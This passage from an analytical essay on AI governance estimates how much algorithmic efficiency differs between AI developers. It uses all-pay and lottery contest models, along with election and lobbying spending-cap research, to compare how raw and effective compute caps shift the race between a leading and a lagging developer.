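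Both are company claims, and the first extrapolates a curve from small models, which is risky if the gain depends on scale. That claim does not describe the finished products, which differ greatly in capability. eWeek's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark' AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 and Llama 4 Maverick 18 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If the first claim is right and the rest of the field improved 3.5-fold in that year, Meta's efficiency rose about threefold relative to an average developer's. A threefold gap between a large company with outdated methods and its competitors is plausible.

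### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

DeepSeek and Moonshot do well in the comparisons above despite having far fewer chips than the largest American companies. One explanation is that scarcity forced them to use compute more efficiently. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in the next two years. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes compute-efficient models and software optimization as China's way of innovating under this constraint. Brookings similarly describes Chinese laboratories as focused on getting more performance out of limited compute and memory, through mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to others.

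Smaller developers might also take more chances, because a failed experiment wastes far less money in a small training run than in a very large one. In the Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho grants that this may push developers with little compute towards risky ideas with large potential savings, while richer companies keep to proven recipes.

Ho nevertheless thinks that companies with more compute probably innovate faster. New algorithms have to be tested, often at considerable scale, and most research compute goes to such work. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and MiniMax spent $141 million. Excluding the final runs, OpenAI spent about 40 times as much as MiniMax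 on experiments and other research.

Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also produced important techniques, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, but it published them, so American companies can use them too. If both sides adopt a technique and gain equally from it, their efficiency ratio stays the same and a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold, whichever company invented the technique.

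The scarcity argument has little statistical support. Mertens and colleagues found that developers whose models were ten times larger had a compute factor 6.6 points lower, on the scale from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 61 for Nvidia. The result was not statistically significant. Errors in the compute figures would produce the same pattern by themselves, because overstating a developer's compute makes the developer look both larger and less efficient.

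Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a better explanation of how poorer companies keep up. Epoch AI argues that it probably reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

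This calculation also yields a value for *a*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, a seven-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of about 4.5-fold in effective compute. Chinese companies therefore perform as if they got 3.6 times as much out of each operation as American companies. The 6.5 months attributed to distillation are worth a factor of 4, which is more than the full 3.6, so none of the ratio can be credited to better algorithms. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag because American companies delay releasing their best models. The longer lag lowers the overall ratio from 3.6 to 2.4.

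The estimate treats two groups of companies as two developers, and it uses total compute instead of the compute used in particular training runs. But it is consistent with Ho's judgment that poorer companies close part of a tenfold gap but probably cannot close all of it. That judgment applies to a race without a cap. If a raw cap allowed both sides the same number of operations, a threefold efficiency advantage would put the poorer side ahead, provided it could still learn from stronger models.

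### Hidden compute and tuned benchmarks

Some of the measured differences would carry over to a race under a cap. For example, a company with better training data would keep its advantage under a cap on raw compute, just as a company with better algorithms would.

Distillation is harder to interpret because the measured ratios leave out the stronger model's compute. This omission benefited the two companies at the top of the regression. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, by cutting down and distilling a larger model. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by other models. Their factor of 61 is therefore poor evidence of what either company could do with 10^25 operations and no stronger model to learn from.

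Post-training can distort the comparison in either direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and scored 144.9. A smaller Qwen model, trained to reason before answering, had scored 145.8 two months earlier with less than a third of the compute. Comparing only these two models would suggest a threefold efficiency gap within one company. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found the move to reasoning models to be as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Companies were adopting this method at different times in 2025, so a large gap between two of them could have come from one adopting it a few months earlier.

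Developers that tune their models for benchmarks look more efficient than they are. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI therefore warns against relying on single benchmarks, and notes that distilled models may do worse on tasks the benchmarks don't cover. An index that combines many benchmarks reduces the problem, but a developer can still tune for several popular ones at once.

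### Low, middle and high values

A reasonable low value for *a* is 1.5, for companies of similar standing that hire from one another and read the same papers. The full regression estimates that OpenAI is 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic and 1.7 times as efficient as Google. The three Chinese models with nearly equal compute differ in efficiency by a factor of 1.6 to 2 for most of the slopes that fit the Llama data.

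The middle value for the ratio of algorithmic efficiency between developers is 3. The lag of Chinese companies implies a ratio of 2.4 to 3.6 when distillation is included, and Meta's claim implies that its efficiency rose about threefold relative to the field in a year. The regression on larger models puts OpenAI's efficiency at 4 times Google's, though with wide error. A ratio of 3 is reasonable for a race between companies that are both near the frontier but differ in methods, data or access to stronger models.

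The high estimate for the gap in algorithmic efficiency between frontier developers is a factor of 10. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 used a tenth of the compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Ratios of 40 or more appear only in comparisons that involve Grok 4, small distilled models or groups of minor developers. Gaps that large may be real in particular cases, but the evidence is too weak to treat them as normal between two companies competing for the frontier.

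These values are judgments without calculated probabilities, and none of them shows which developer is most efficient. OpenAI is ahead of DeepSeek in the regression but behind it in the comparisons that use disclosed compute.

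## The race under a cap on raw operations

The harm a raw cap does to a laggard that relies on buying more operations depends on how the winner of the race is determined. The calculations in this section apply standard contest theory to two developers and do not come from a published study of AI.

Both developers value winning at V, and an operation costs each of them one unit of money. With x operations, the laggard has effective compute of x and the leader has ax. Effective compute of y therefore costs the laggard y and the leader y/a. Each developer chooses without seeing the other's choice.

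### The all-pay race without a cap

The laggard will never buy more than V operations, because even certain victory would not cover the cost. The leader can match V of the laggard's operations with V/a of its own, so by buying slightly more than V/a it can guarantee victory and keep V − V/a, or V(1 − 1/a).

The leader won't always reach V, though. If the laggard knew it would, the laggard would stay out, and the leader could then win with far less. But if the leader always chose some lower level, the laggard could beat it by going slightly higher. No predictable choice is stable, so both developers randomize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) shows that a two-player race of this kind has exactly one equilibrium. In it, both players spread their choices over the same range starting at zero, and at most one of them chooses exactly zero with positive probability.

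Players randomize only over choices that give them the same expected payoff, and this determines the probabilities. Let P_lead(y) be the probability that the leader's effective compute is y or less, and P_lag(y) the same for the laggard. The laggard expects to gain nothing, so at every y

V·P_lead(y) − y = 0, which gives P_lead(y) = y/V.

The leader expects V(1 − 1/a) at every y, so

V·P_lag(y) − y/a = V − V/a, which gives P_lag(y) = 1 − 1/a + y/(aV).

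The leader therefore spreads its choices evenly between 0 and V. Setting y to zero in the last formula gives the probability that the laggard stays out, 1 − 1/a. The laggard enters with probability 1/a. When it does, it also spreads its choices evenly between 0 and V, so it wins half of those races. Its overall chance of winning is 1/(2a), and the leader's is 1 − 1/(2a). Each spends V/(2a) on average, for a total of V/a.

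### What the cap changes

Suppose neither developer may use more than k operations, where k is less than V. The laggard cannot exceed an effective level of k. The leader can beat that level with just over k/a operations, which is within the cap, so it can guarantee itself V − k/a.

The leader's condition becomes

V·P_lag(y) − y/a = V − k/a, which gives P_lag(y) = 1 − (k − y)/(aV).

The laggard now stays out with probability 1 − k/(aV) and otherwise spreads its choices evenly up to k. The laggard's condition has not changed, so P_lead(y) is still y/V below k. The leader therefore chooses a level below k with a probability of only k/V. With the remaining probability, 1 − k/V, it chooses a level just above k, where it is certain to win.

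The laggard wins only if it enters (probability k/(aV)), the leader stays below k (probability k/V), and the laggard then comes out ahead (probability one half). Its probability of winning is the product of these, k²/(2aV²). Expected total spending is the prize, V, minus what the developers expect to keep. The laggard expects to keep nothing and the leader expects to keep V − k/a, so expected total spending is k/a.

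With a prize of 100, an efficiency ratio of 2 and a cap of 40, the results are as follows.

| | No cap | Raw cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard stays out | 50% | 80% |
| Leader wins | 75% | 96% |
| Total spending | 50 | 20 |
| Leader's expected payoff | 50 | 80 |
| Laggard's expected payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Most operations the leader uses | 50 | just over 20 |
| Average effective compute of the better model | 58 | 33 |

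The cap slows the race, since the better model has on average a little over half the effective compute it would have without a cap. But the leader gets all the money the cap saves. Tightening the cap further makes the race more lopsided. The laggard's chance of winning is (k/V)² times what it was without a cap, so halving the cap cuts that chance to a quarter.

The leader never uses much more than half of what the cap allows. In most races the laggard trains nothing, and when it does train, it usually stays well below the limit. A regulator looking at the size of training runs could easily but wrongly conclude that the cap had no effect. *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) makes the same point about elections. In the Canadian federal races of 1997 and 2000, 89 percent of candidates spent less than 90 percent of their limit, but the limits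 may still have mattered. In the paper's model, a limit changes how much both candidates spend even though neither is likely to spend exactly the limit.

A general theorem in *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) confirms the payoffs without solving for the probabilities. A contestant's "reach" is the highest effort at which certain victory would still cover its cost. In a contest for one prize, the second-highest reach is the threshold. Each contestant's expected payoff is the value of the prize minus its cost of reaching the threshold, or zero if that is negative. Without a cap, the laggard's reach of V is the threshold, so the leader's expected payoff is V − V/a. The cap acts like a cost that rises almost vertically above k, which lowers the laggard's reach to k and raises the leader's expected payoff to V − k/a.

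The theorem also applies when the loser recovers some of its costs, perhaps by selling the weaker model. Siegel shows that a contestant's expected payoff does not depend on how much it pays when it loses, provided it pays something. If losers in the example recovered half their spending, the leader's expected payoff would still be 80. The laggard's chance of winning would fall from 4 percent to about 2.4 percent, because the leader would compete harder if losing were cheaper.

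If developers differ only in algorithmic efficiency and there is one prize, Siegel's results imply that only the two most efficient take part, however many developers there are. The relevant ratio is then between those two developers' efficiencies. For two top companies with similar methods, it is probably closer to the low estimate of 1.5 than to the high estimate of 10.

### The same cap in a lottery contest

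If the leader uses x₁ operations and the laggard uses x₂, the leader's share of total effective compute, and so its chance of winning the lottery, is

a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂).

Each developer adds operations until one more would raise its expected winnings by exactly what it costs. For the leader, an extra operation is worth V·a·x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)². For the laggard it is worth V·a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)². Setting both equal to 1 shows that x₁ and x₂ must be the same, and solving for that amount gives

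x = aV/(1 + a)².

The two developers spend equally, and the leader's chance is a/(1 + a), which is two thirds when a is 2.

If the cap is below this amount, both developers train at the cap. They still use equal numbers of operations, so the leader's chance of winning remains a/(1 + a), the same as without a cap.

In a lottery contest with a prize of 100 and a ratio of 2, each developer would choose about 22 operations, so a cap of 40 would have no effect. A cap of 10 would save each developer about 12, raising the leader's expected payoff from 44 to 57 and the laggard's from 11 to 23. The laggard could therefore support a raw cap, because it would spend less and have the same odds of winning. In the all-pay race, the laggard gains nothing from the cap and loses most of its chance of winning.

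The models differ because the leader can guarantee a win only in the all-pay model, by beating the most the laggard can achieve under the cap. Once the cap is low enough that this takes little compute, the leader usually does it and the laggard usually gives up. In the lottery model, each extra operation raises the laggard's chance of winning, so the laggard keeps training.

The next table compares the two models for several efficiency ratios, including the low, middle and high estimates of 1.5, 3 and 10. The prize is again 100.

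| Efficiency ratio | All-pay, no cap | All-pay, cap of 40 | Lottery, with or without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 50.5% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 94.7% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 96.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.9% |

In the capped all-pay race, the size of the leader's advantage hardly matters. A 1 percent efficiency edge gives the leader a 92 percent chance of winning, because it can slightly exceed the laggard's maximum effective compute without breaking the cap. If the algorithms were equal, both developers would train at the cap of 40 and each would win half the time. In the lottery, a 1 percent edge raises the leader's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point.

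The 92 percent is unrealistic as a forecast because it assumes the better model always wins, however small the difference. Intermediate models of the race raise each developer's effective compute to a power r before calculating the shares. The lottery has r = 1, and a higher r makes the race more sensitive to small differences. Under a cap of 10, a leader that is twice as efficient wins 80 percent of the time when r is 2 and 89 percent when r is 3. With a 1 percent edge, it wins less than 51 percent of the time in both cases. A large efficiency gap matters in all these models, but a tiny one is decisive only when the outcome involves almost no luck.

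### When the laggard is richer

So far, both developers could buy as many operations as they wanted at the same price. When the laggard has the larger budget, a raw cap can put the leader ahead, as in the earlier example. Suppose the laggard can afford 10 operations and the leader only 3, and the leader is again twice as efficient.

The order changes well before the cap falls to the leader's budget of 3. The next table again uses a prize of 100, which is large enough that both developers use all the compute they can in a lottery contest. The compute columns show the most each developer can reach.

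| Raw cap | Laggard's effective compute | Leader's effective compute | Leader's chance, lottery | Leader's chance, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 37.5% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 42.9% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 54.5% | 99.94% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 66.7% | 99.98% |

The reversal happens when the cap falls below the product of the leader's budget and the efficiency ratio, which is 6 here. A cap between 3 and 6 puts the leader ahead even though it is too high to restrict the leader. As the cap tightens, the leader's odds of winning rise gradually in the lottery but jump from near zero to near certainty in the all-pay race. In the all-pay race, a cap of 8 doesn't help the leader because the rich laggard can still outbid it.

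A richer developer may also pay less for each operation, as a company that designs its own chips might. Suppose neither developer has a fixed budget, and the leader pays 1 for each operation while the laggard pays a quarter of that. With a prize of 100, the leader would buy at most 100 operations, for an effective level of 200. The laggard can reach the same level for 50, so without a cap it wins three quarters of all-pay races.

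A cap of 199 operations raises the leader's chance of winning from 25 percent to about 75 percent, even though the laggard would never have used more than about 200 operations without a cap. The cap stops the laggard just short of the leader's maximum, so the leader can guarantee victory with just over 99.5 operations and still make a small net gain.

This cap also speeds up the race. It replaces the laggard's comfortable advantage with a close contest in which neither developer expects to keep much. Total spending rises from 50 to almost 100, and the average effective compute of the better model rises from 117 to 166. The cap would have to fall to about 134 to bring that average back to 117. A government that starts with a loose cap and plans to tighten it later could therefore speed up the race at first.

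In the lottery version, the leader's chance of winning rises steadily as the cap comes down, without the jump. With no cap, the laggard uses about 89 operations and the leader about 22, which gives the leader a one in three chance. That chance reaches one half at a cap of 50 and two thirds at a cap of about 22, and stays at two thirds under tighter caps.

The literature on spending caps suggests that a cap raises total spending only in special cases. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that a cap can do so in a two-player all-pay contest but not in a lottery. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, find that when a higher bid does not guarantee victory, total bids are highest without a cap. According to *Bid caps in large contests*, rigid caps always reduce total costs when many unequal contestants compete for many prizes. The risk that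 a cap speeds up the race seems greatest when there are two developers, small differences decide the winner and the cap is loose.

### Spending limits in elections

Economists have studied nearly the same problem in election campaigns. Candidates differ in how many votes they get for each dollar, just as developers differ in algorithmic efficiency. They also differ in fundraising ability, and supporters of spending limits argue that limits stop incumbents from exploiting their advantage in it. Pastine and Pastine (2012) include both differences and note that "spending caps limit the face value of spending, not the effective units". Likewise, a raw compute cap limits the number of operations a developer can use, not the effective compute it gets from them.

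Their model also includes a head start, which means that voters prefer one candidate before any spending. If the head start is zero and one candidate is *a* times as effective as the other, the model's formulas reduce to the ones above for the capped all-pay race. Without a limit, the candidate with the lower cost per effective unit has the advantage, so cheap fundraising can make up for an ineffective campaign. Under a binding limit, fundraising no longer determines who has the advantage. If the more effective candidate also has a head start, however small, tightening the limit always raises that candidate's chance of winning, even against a much better fundraiser.

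The model grew out of work by Adam Meirowitz (2008), who examined spending limits when candidates differ only in how cheaply they can raise and spend money. Two such candidates can tie at the limit, and the result then depends on how voters break ties. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Comment on: Electoral Contests, Incumbency Advantages, and Campaign Finance*, added a head start and found that this ambiguity no longer arises. Even a barely binding limit can shift the advantage from the better fundraiser to the candidate whom voters already prefer. The cap of 199 likewise shifts the advantage to the developer with better algorithms.

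The head start has its own counterpart in AI. A developer might be allowed to keep building on a model that it trained before the cap began. Suppose the laggard has a head start of h units of effective compute in this form. At the cap, it reaches k + h and the leader reaches ak. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if

k > h/(a − 1).

With a prize of 100, a ratio of 2 and a head start of 20, the dividing line is a cap of 20. Applying the formulas of Pastine and Pastine to the all-pay race gives these chances.

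| Raw cap | Leader's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 40 | 96% |
| 25 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 1.25% |
| Below 10 | 0% |

A moderate cap helps the developer with better algorithms, but a very tight one prevents it from training enough to catch up. Below a cap of 10, it cannot overcome its rival's head start even if the rival trains nothing.

This could matter for a cap of 10^24 operations, the strictest of the current proposals. Suppose the laggard's old model is ahead of the leader's by 10^26 units of effective compute, and both may keep building on what they have. The leader would then need to be more than 101 times as efficient as the laggard to overtake it in one run, far more than any plausible gap between frontier companies. A cap that low would mostly keep developers in the order they held when it began. This calculation simplifies by assuming that new training adds to the old effective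 compute, but rules about existing models could matter as much as the cap itself.

The evidence from elections is mixed. Otsubo (2012) ran a laboratory experiment in which the only difference between two candidates was that the incumbent won ties. Tighter spending limits entrenched the incumbent, as theory predicts, but the experiment only partly supported some of the theory's other predictions. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, found the opposite effect in real elections. A reform in Brazil limited spending in mayoral races, and a kink in the formula for the limits made it possible to isolate their effect. Stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to win re-election.

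The two findings are compatible if money was an important part of the Brazilian mayors' advantage. A limit weakens an advantage in money and strengthens one that doesn't depend on spending. The Brazilian study also suggests that a cap can bring in new competitors, a possibility the two-developer model leaves out. A start-up that could never pay for a run of 10^27 operations might be able to pay for one of 10^25. If its algorithms were good enough, it could take the lead from the established companies.

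### If capability is valuable in itself

Real developers are likely to use more of their allowance than the all-pay model predicts, because even an AI model that loses the race brings in customers.

Suppose each unit of effective compute is worth w to a developer whether it wins or not, at least up to the level it can reach under the cap. Each operation brings the leader aw and the laggard w, and costs either developer 1. If aw is greater than 1, the leader profits from every operation the cap allows, so it trains at the cap. Its effective compute is then ak, which the laggard cannot match, so the leader always wins the all-pay race.

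With a ratio of 2 and a cap of 40, the leader reaches 80. If w is 0.6, the laggard loses money on every operation and stays out. If w is 1.2, the laggard also trains at the cap and reaches 40. In both cases the leader's model has twice the effective compute it needs to win. The cap therefore slows the race less than the pure all-pay model predicts, because in that model the leader stops just above the laggard's maximum.

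This version probably fits the stricter proposals best. Companies that now pay for runs of around 10^27 operations would surely find it worthwhile to train up to a cap of 10^24 or 10^25, so both developers would use their full allowance and the leader would be ahead by a factor of *a*. In a lottery contest, the leader would win with probability a/(1 + a), the same as before.

The all-pay results also assume that the prize V is fixed, but winning with a more capable model might be worth more, or a rival's progress might make winning worth less. Betto and Thomas analyse contests in which effort changes the value of the prize, and find cases where the contestant with higher costs gets the larger payoff. The more efficient developer therefore doesn't necessarily get the larger payoff in every all-pay race.

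The other assumption is that neither developer sees the other's choice. If the laggard committed first and the leader saw its choice, the leader would outdo any run the laggard could profitably make, so the laggard would stay out. If the leader committed first, it would make its run just large enough to keep the laggard out. The leader would win for certain in both cases, with or without a cap, though when it moves first the cap lowers what it must spend to keep the laggard out from V/a to k/a. The rise from 75 to 96 percent in the main example therefore depends on secrecy, but developers do learn something about each other's plans from chip orders, data-centre construction and departing staff.

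All these results also assume that the laggard does not respond to the cap by improving its algorithms.

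## The race under a cap on effective compute

An effective cap sets a different raw cap for each developer. If the limit is c units of effective compute, measured against the laggard's algorithms, the laggard may use c operations, while the leader, whose algorithms are a times as efficient, may use only c/a. With c = 40 and a = 2, the laggard may use 40 operations and the leader 20. Under a raw cap, the leader could guarantee a win by slightly exceeding the laggard's maximum effective compute, but an effective cap prevents this because both developers have the same maximum.

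The other assumptions stay the same, except that two developers who both train at the cap now tie, and each then wins with probability one half.

### Tight caps and loose caps

If c is less than V/2, both developers train at the cap. The laggard expects V/2 − c and the leader V/2 − c/a, both positive. A developer that trained less would certainly lose, and training more is illegal, so neither has a reason to change.

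With a prize of 100, an efficiency ratio of 2 and a cap of 40, each developer wins half the time. The leader spends 20 and nets 30 on average, while the laggard spends 40 and nets 10. Together they spend 60, more than the 50 they would spend without a cap.

A cap between V/2 and V is too expensive for the laggard to match every time, because an even chance of winning is worth only V/2. Both developers then randomize. Up to a level b, they choose with the same probabilities as in the race without a cap:

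P_lead(y) = y/V and P_lag(y) = 1 − 1/a + y/(aV).

Neither chooses anything between b and c, and all the remaining probability falls on the cap itself. The laggard must expect to gain nothing there either, so

V·(1 + b/V)/2 − c = 0, which gives b = 2c − V.

With a cap of 60, b is 20. The leader trains at the cap 80 percent of the time and the laggard 40 percent of the time. The laggard stays out half the time, as it would without a cap. The leader still wins 75 percent of races, total spending is still 50, and the payoffs are still 50 and 0. Only the sizes of the training runs change, and the better model's average effective compute falls from 58 to 54.

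### Why a level race can cost more

The result comes from *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998), which examined limits on what lobbyists may spend to win a political favour. In its model, two lobbyists pay the same for each dollar of influence but value the favour differently. A developer that is twice as efficient corresponds to a lobbyist who values the favour twice as much, and effective compute corresponds to the lobbyist's bid.

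Without a cap, the laggard often stays out of the race, so the leader can often win with a fairly small model. Under a tight effective cap, the laggard can spend 40 for an even chance at a prize worth 100, so it always enters, and the leader has to train at the cap to match it. In the example, the laggard's average spending rises from 25 to 40 and the leader's falls from 25 to 20.

Spending under a tight cap is c + c/a, compared with V/a without one. The cap therefore raises spending when

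V/(1 + a) < c < V/2.

The range widens as the efficiency gap grows. The next table uses a prize of 100.

| Efficiency ratio | Spending without a cap | Effective caps that raise spending | Spending at a cap just below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.7 | 40 to 50 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 to 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 to 50 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 to 50 | 55 |

A regulator would not know V, so it could not be sure of avoiding this range. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular case, but always lowers the total that a government should expect in advance. The second finding doesn't hold for every race between developers. Suppose a regulator knows that the efficiency ratio is 2 but thinks that the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. An effective cap of 75 would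 then raise expected spending from 50 to about 56.

Che and Gale suggest that limits on research and development could have the same effect and even bring an innovation forward. Whether this applies to AI depends on what drives progress. The effective cap of 40 raises the two developers' combined effective compute from 75 to 80, but lowers the better model's average from 58 to 40. In general, the better model averages V/2 + V/(6a) without a cap, which is more than any tight effective cap allows. If the danger comes from the most capable model, the cap slows the race even when it makes it more expensive.

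An effective cap can also draw more developers into the race. Without a cap, only the two most efficient developers take part in an all-pay race. Suppose three developers have efficiencies of 3, 2 and 1, relative to the least efficient, and the prize is 100. Under an effective cap of 30, all three train at the limit and each has a one-in-three chance of winning. The least efficient spends 30 for an expected prize of 33.3, so entering is barely worthwhile. The cap would limit the capability of the best model, but more developers would have a model that matches it.

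### When developers can pay to exceed the cap

Real limits are often less rigid. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) gives the example of American baseball and basketball teams, which may exceed their salary caps if they pay a luxury tax. The paper shows that such a cap lowers the bids but doesn't change total costs, including penalties, or each side's chance of winning, as long as costs rise continuously and by the same amount for both sides.

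In their model, the two sides have the same costs but value the prize differently. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (Che and Gale, 2006) allows costs to differ, which is closer to the case of two developers. The effect of a cap then depends on the penalty for exceeding it. A fine that costs the more efficient side less for the same excess changes nothing, but a penalty equally heavy for both narrows the gap between them and raises total costs.

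For AI developers, raw and effective caps differ in whether a regulator charges for excess operations or excess effective compute. Under the same effective cap of 40, with a fee of 1 for each unit over the limit, the laggard would go no higher than 70, spending 70 on operations and 30 on fees.

- If the fee is on operations, the leader reaches 70 with 35 operations, which is 15 over its allowance of 20. That costs 50 in all, exactly what it would have cost to match the laggard's maximum without a cap. Total costs stay at 50, and the leader still wins 75 percent of the time.
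- If the fee is on effective compute, the leader pays 35 for the operations and 30 in fees. Total costs rise to 65, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 25 to about 36 percent.

Both fees slow the race, cutting the better model's average effective compute from 58 to 47 with a fee on operations and to 49 with a fee on effective compute. But a regulator that wanted an even race would need a rigid limit, or a fee high enough to have the same effect.

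### Who wins a tie

Two developers at the same effective cap have equally good models, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the result. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) extends Che and Gale's model to any tie-breaking rule, and the results vary greatly with the rule.

Total spending is highest under a milder cap that slightly favours the laggard. With a prize of 100 and a ratio of 2, the cap would be 66.7 and the laggard would win two thirds of ties. Both developers would train at the cap and together spend 100, the full value of the prize.

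If the leader wins every tie, Che and Gale's effect reverses and a cap reduces spending. This case is mathematically the same as a raw cap, except that the leader needs only to match the laggard's maximum, whereas under a raw cap it must slightly exceed it. With either cap set at 40, the leader wins 96 percent of the time and total spending is 20.

A small error in measuring efficiency can therefore make an even race under an effective cap very uneven if the better model always wins. If a regulator underestimates the leader's efficiency by 1 percent, whether by mistake or because the leader under-reported it, the leader could train with slightly more effective compute than the laggard is allowed. Its chance of winning would then rise from 50 to 96 percent. In a lottery contest, the same error would raise its chance by only a quarter of a percentage point.

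### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments support the levelling effect but not the predicted rise in total bids. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) matched 240 participants in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, in pairs for 40 rounds. The prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other, corresponding to an efficiency ratio of 3. Bids were capped at 200 in one group, far more than the weaker player should ever bid, and at 29 in another. The table covers the second half of each player's rounds in each role, when players had some experience. The observed winning rates are calculated from the average bids and payoffs.

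| | No binding cap, theory | No binding cap, observed | Cap of 29, theory | Cap of 29, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's average bid | 30 | 33.3 | 29 | 25.2 |
| Weaker player's average bid | 10 | 12.4 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Total | 40 | 45.7 | 58 | 45.4 |
| Weaker player's chance of winning | 17% | 22% | 50% | 35% |

The cap encouraged the weaker players, but less than predicted. Over all 40 rounds, they bid nothing 22 percent of the time, although bidding 29 for an even chance of winning 60 was slightly profitable. The stronger players also bid less than predicted, and the two changes cancelled out.

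The flat total is less reassuring for AI developers, because a bid in this experiment corresponds to effective compute, and a leader that is three times as efficient pays a third as much for it. After that conversion, spending on operations would have risen by about a fifth, from 23.5 to 28.6, because the less efficient side did more of the work. Theory predicts that it would almost double, from 20 to 38.7. The experiment did not test players with unequal costs, so the conversion assumes that they would behave in the same way.

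A looser cap of 53 should not have changed the total or the average bids. The total was 52.8, compared with 45.7 without a binding cap, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the weaker player also won every tie, the total rose to 58.2, a statistically significant increase.

Otsubo's experiment is closer to a raw cap, because one side won every tie. The 256 students played 60 rounds each. With a prize of 15, theory predicted that lowering the spending limit from 13 to 8 would raise the favoured side's chance of winning from 60 to 84 percent, and that side did win significantly more often. Under the higher limit, the weaker side stayed out 38 percent of the time, almost twice as often as predicted. In both experiments the weaker side gave up more often than it should have, which suggests that a real laggard might not take full advantage of an effective cap.

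### The effective cap in a lottery contest

Two developers that train up to the same effective cap also have even odds in a lottery contest, because each has half of the total effective compute. The odds are even in the intermediate models too, because equal efforts give equal chances of winning.

With a prize of 100 and an efficiency ratio of 2, total spending without a cap is 44.4. An effective cap of 20 limits the leader to 10 operations and the laggard to 20. Each then wins half the time, and total spending falls to 30. A raw cap of 20 would lower total spending only to 40 and leave the leader's chance of winning at two thirds.

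The odds are exactly even only if the cap is low enough that both developers use their full allowance, which here means a cap of 25 or less. Under an effective cap of 40, the laggard would stop at about 23, and the leader would still win 63 percent of the time.

At this efficiency ratio, no effective cap raises spending in the lottery. Fang's earlier result that a cap cannot raise total bids in a lottery means here that an effective cap cannot raise the developers' combined effective compute, but it does not fully determine what they spend on operations. At ratios above 3, a loose effective cap can raise spending a little, because it replaces the leader's effective compute with the laggard's, which costs more. With a ratio of 5 and a cap of 40, spending rises from 27.8 to 31.2.

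### Who prefers which cap

The next table compares both caps in the all-pay race and the lottery, with a prize of 100 and an efficiency ratio of 2. The caps are 40 in the all-pay race and 20 in the lottery. The last column is the average effective compute of the better model.

| Contest and rule | Leader wins | Total spending | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
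| All-pay, no cap | 75% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 58 |
| All-pay, raw cap of 40 | 96% | 20 | 80 | 0 | 33 |
| All-pay, effective cap of 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Lottery, no cap | 66.7% | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 44 |
| Lottery, raw cap of 20 | 66.7% | 40 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Lottery, effective cap of 20 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

In both models, the leader does best under the raw cap and the laggard does best under the effective cap. In the lottery, the effective cap's greater strictness is only part of the reason. A raw cap of 10 would also hold the better model to 20, and the leader would expect 56.7 and the laggard 23.3. The leader would still prefer the raw cap and the laggard the effective one.

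Here too, the leader would rather have no cap than an effective one, but that can change if the gap is small or the cap is very tight. At a ratio of 1.5, the leader expects 33.3 from an all-pay race without a cap and 36.7 under an effective cap of 20, because it saves more in spending than its better odds of winning were worth. Two companies with similar algorithms could therefore both support a strict effective cap, even though the leader would still argue for a raw one.

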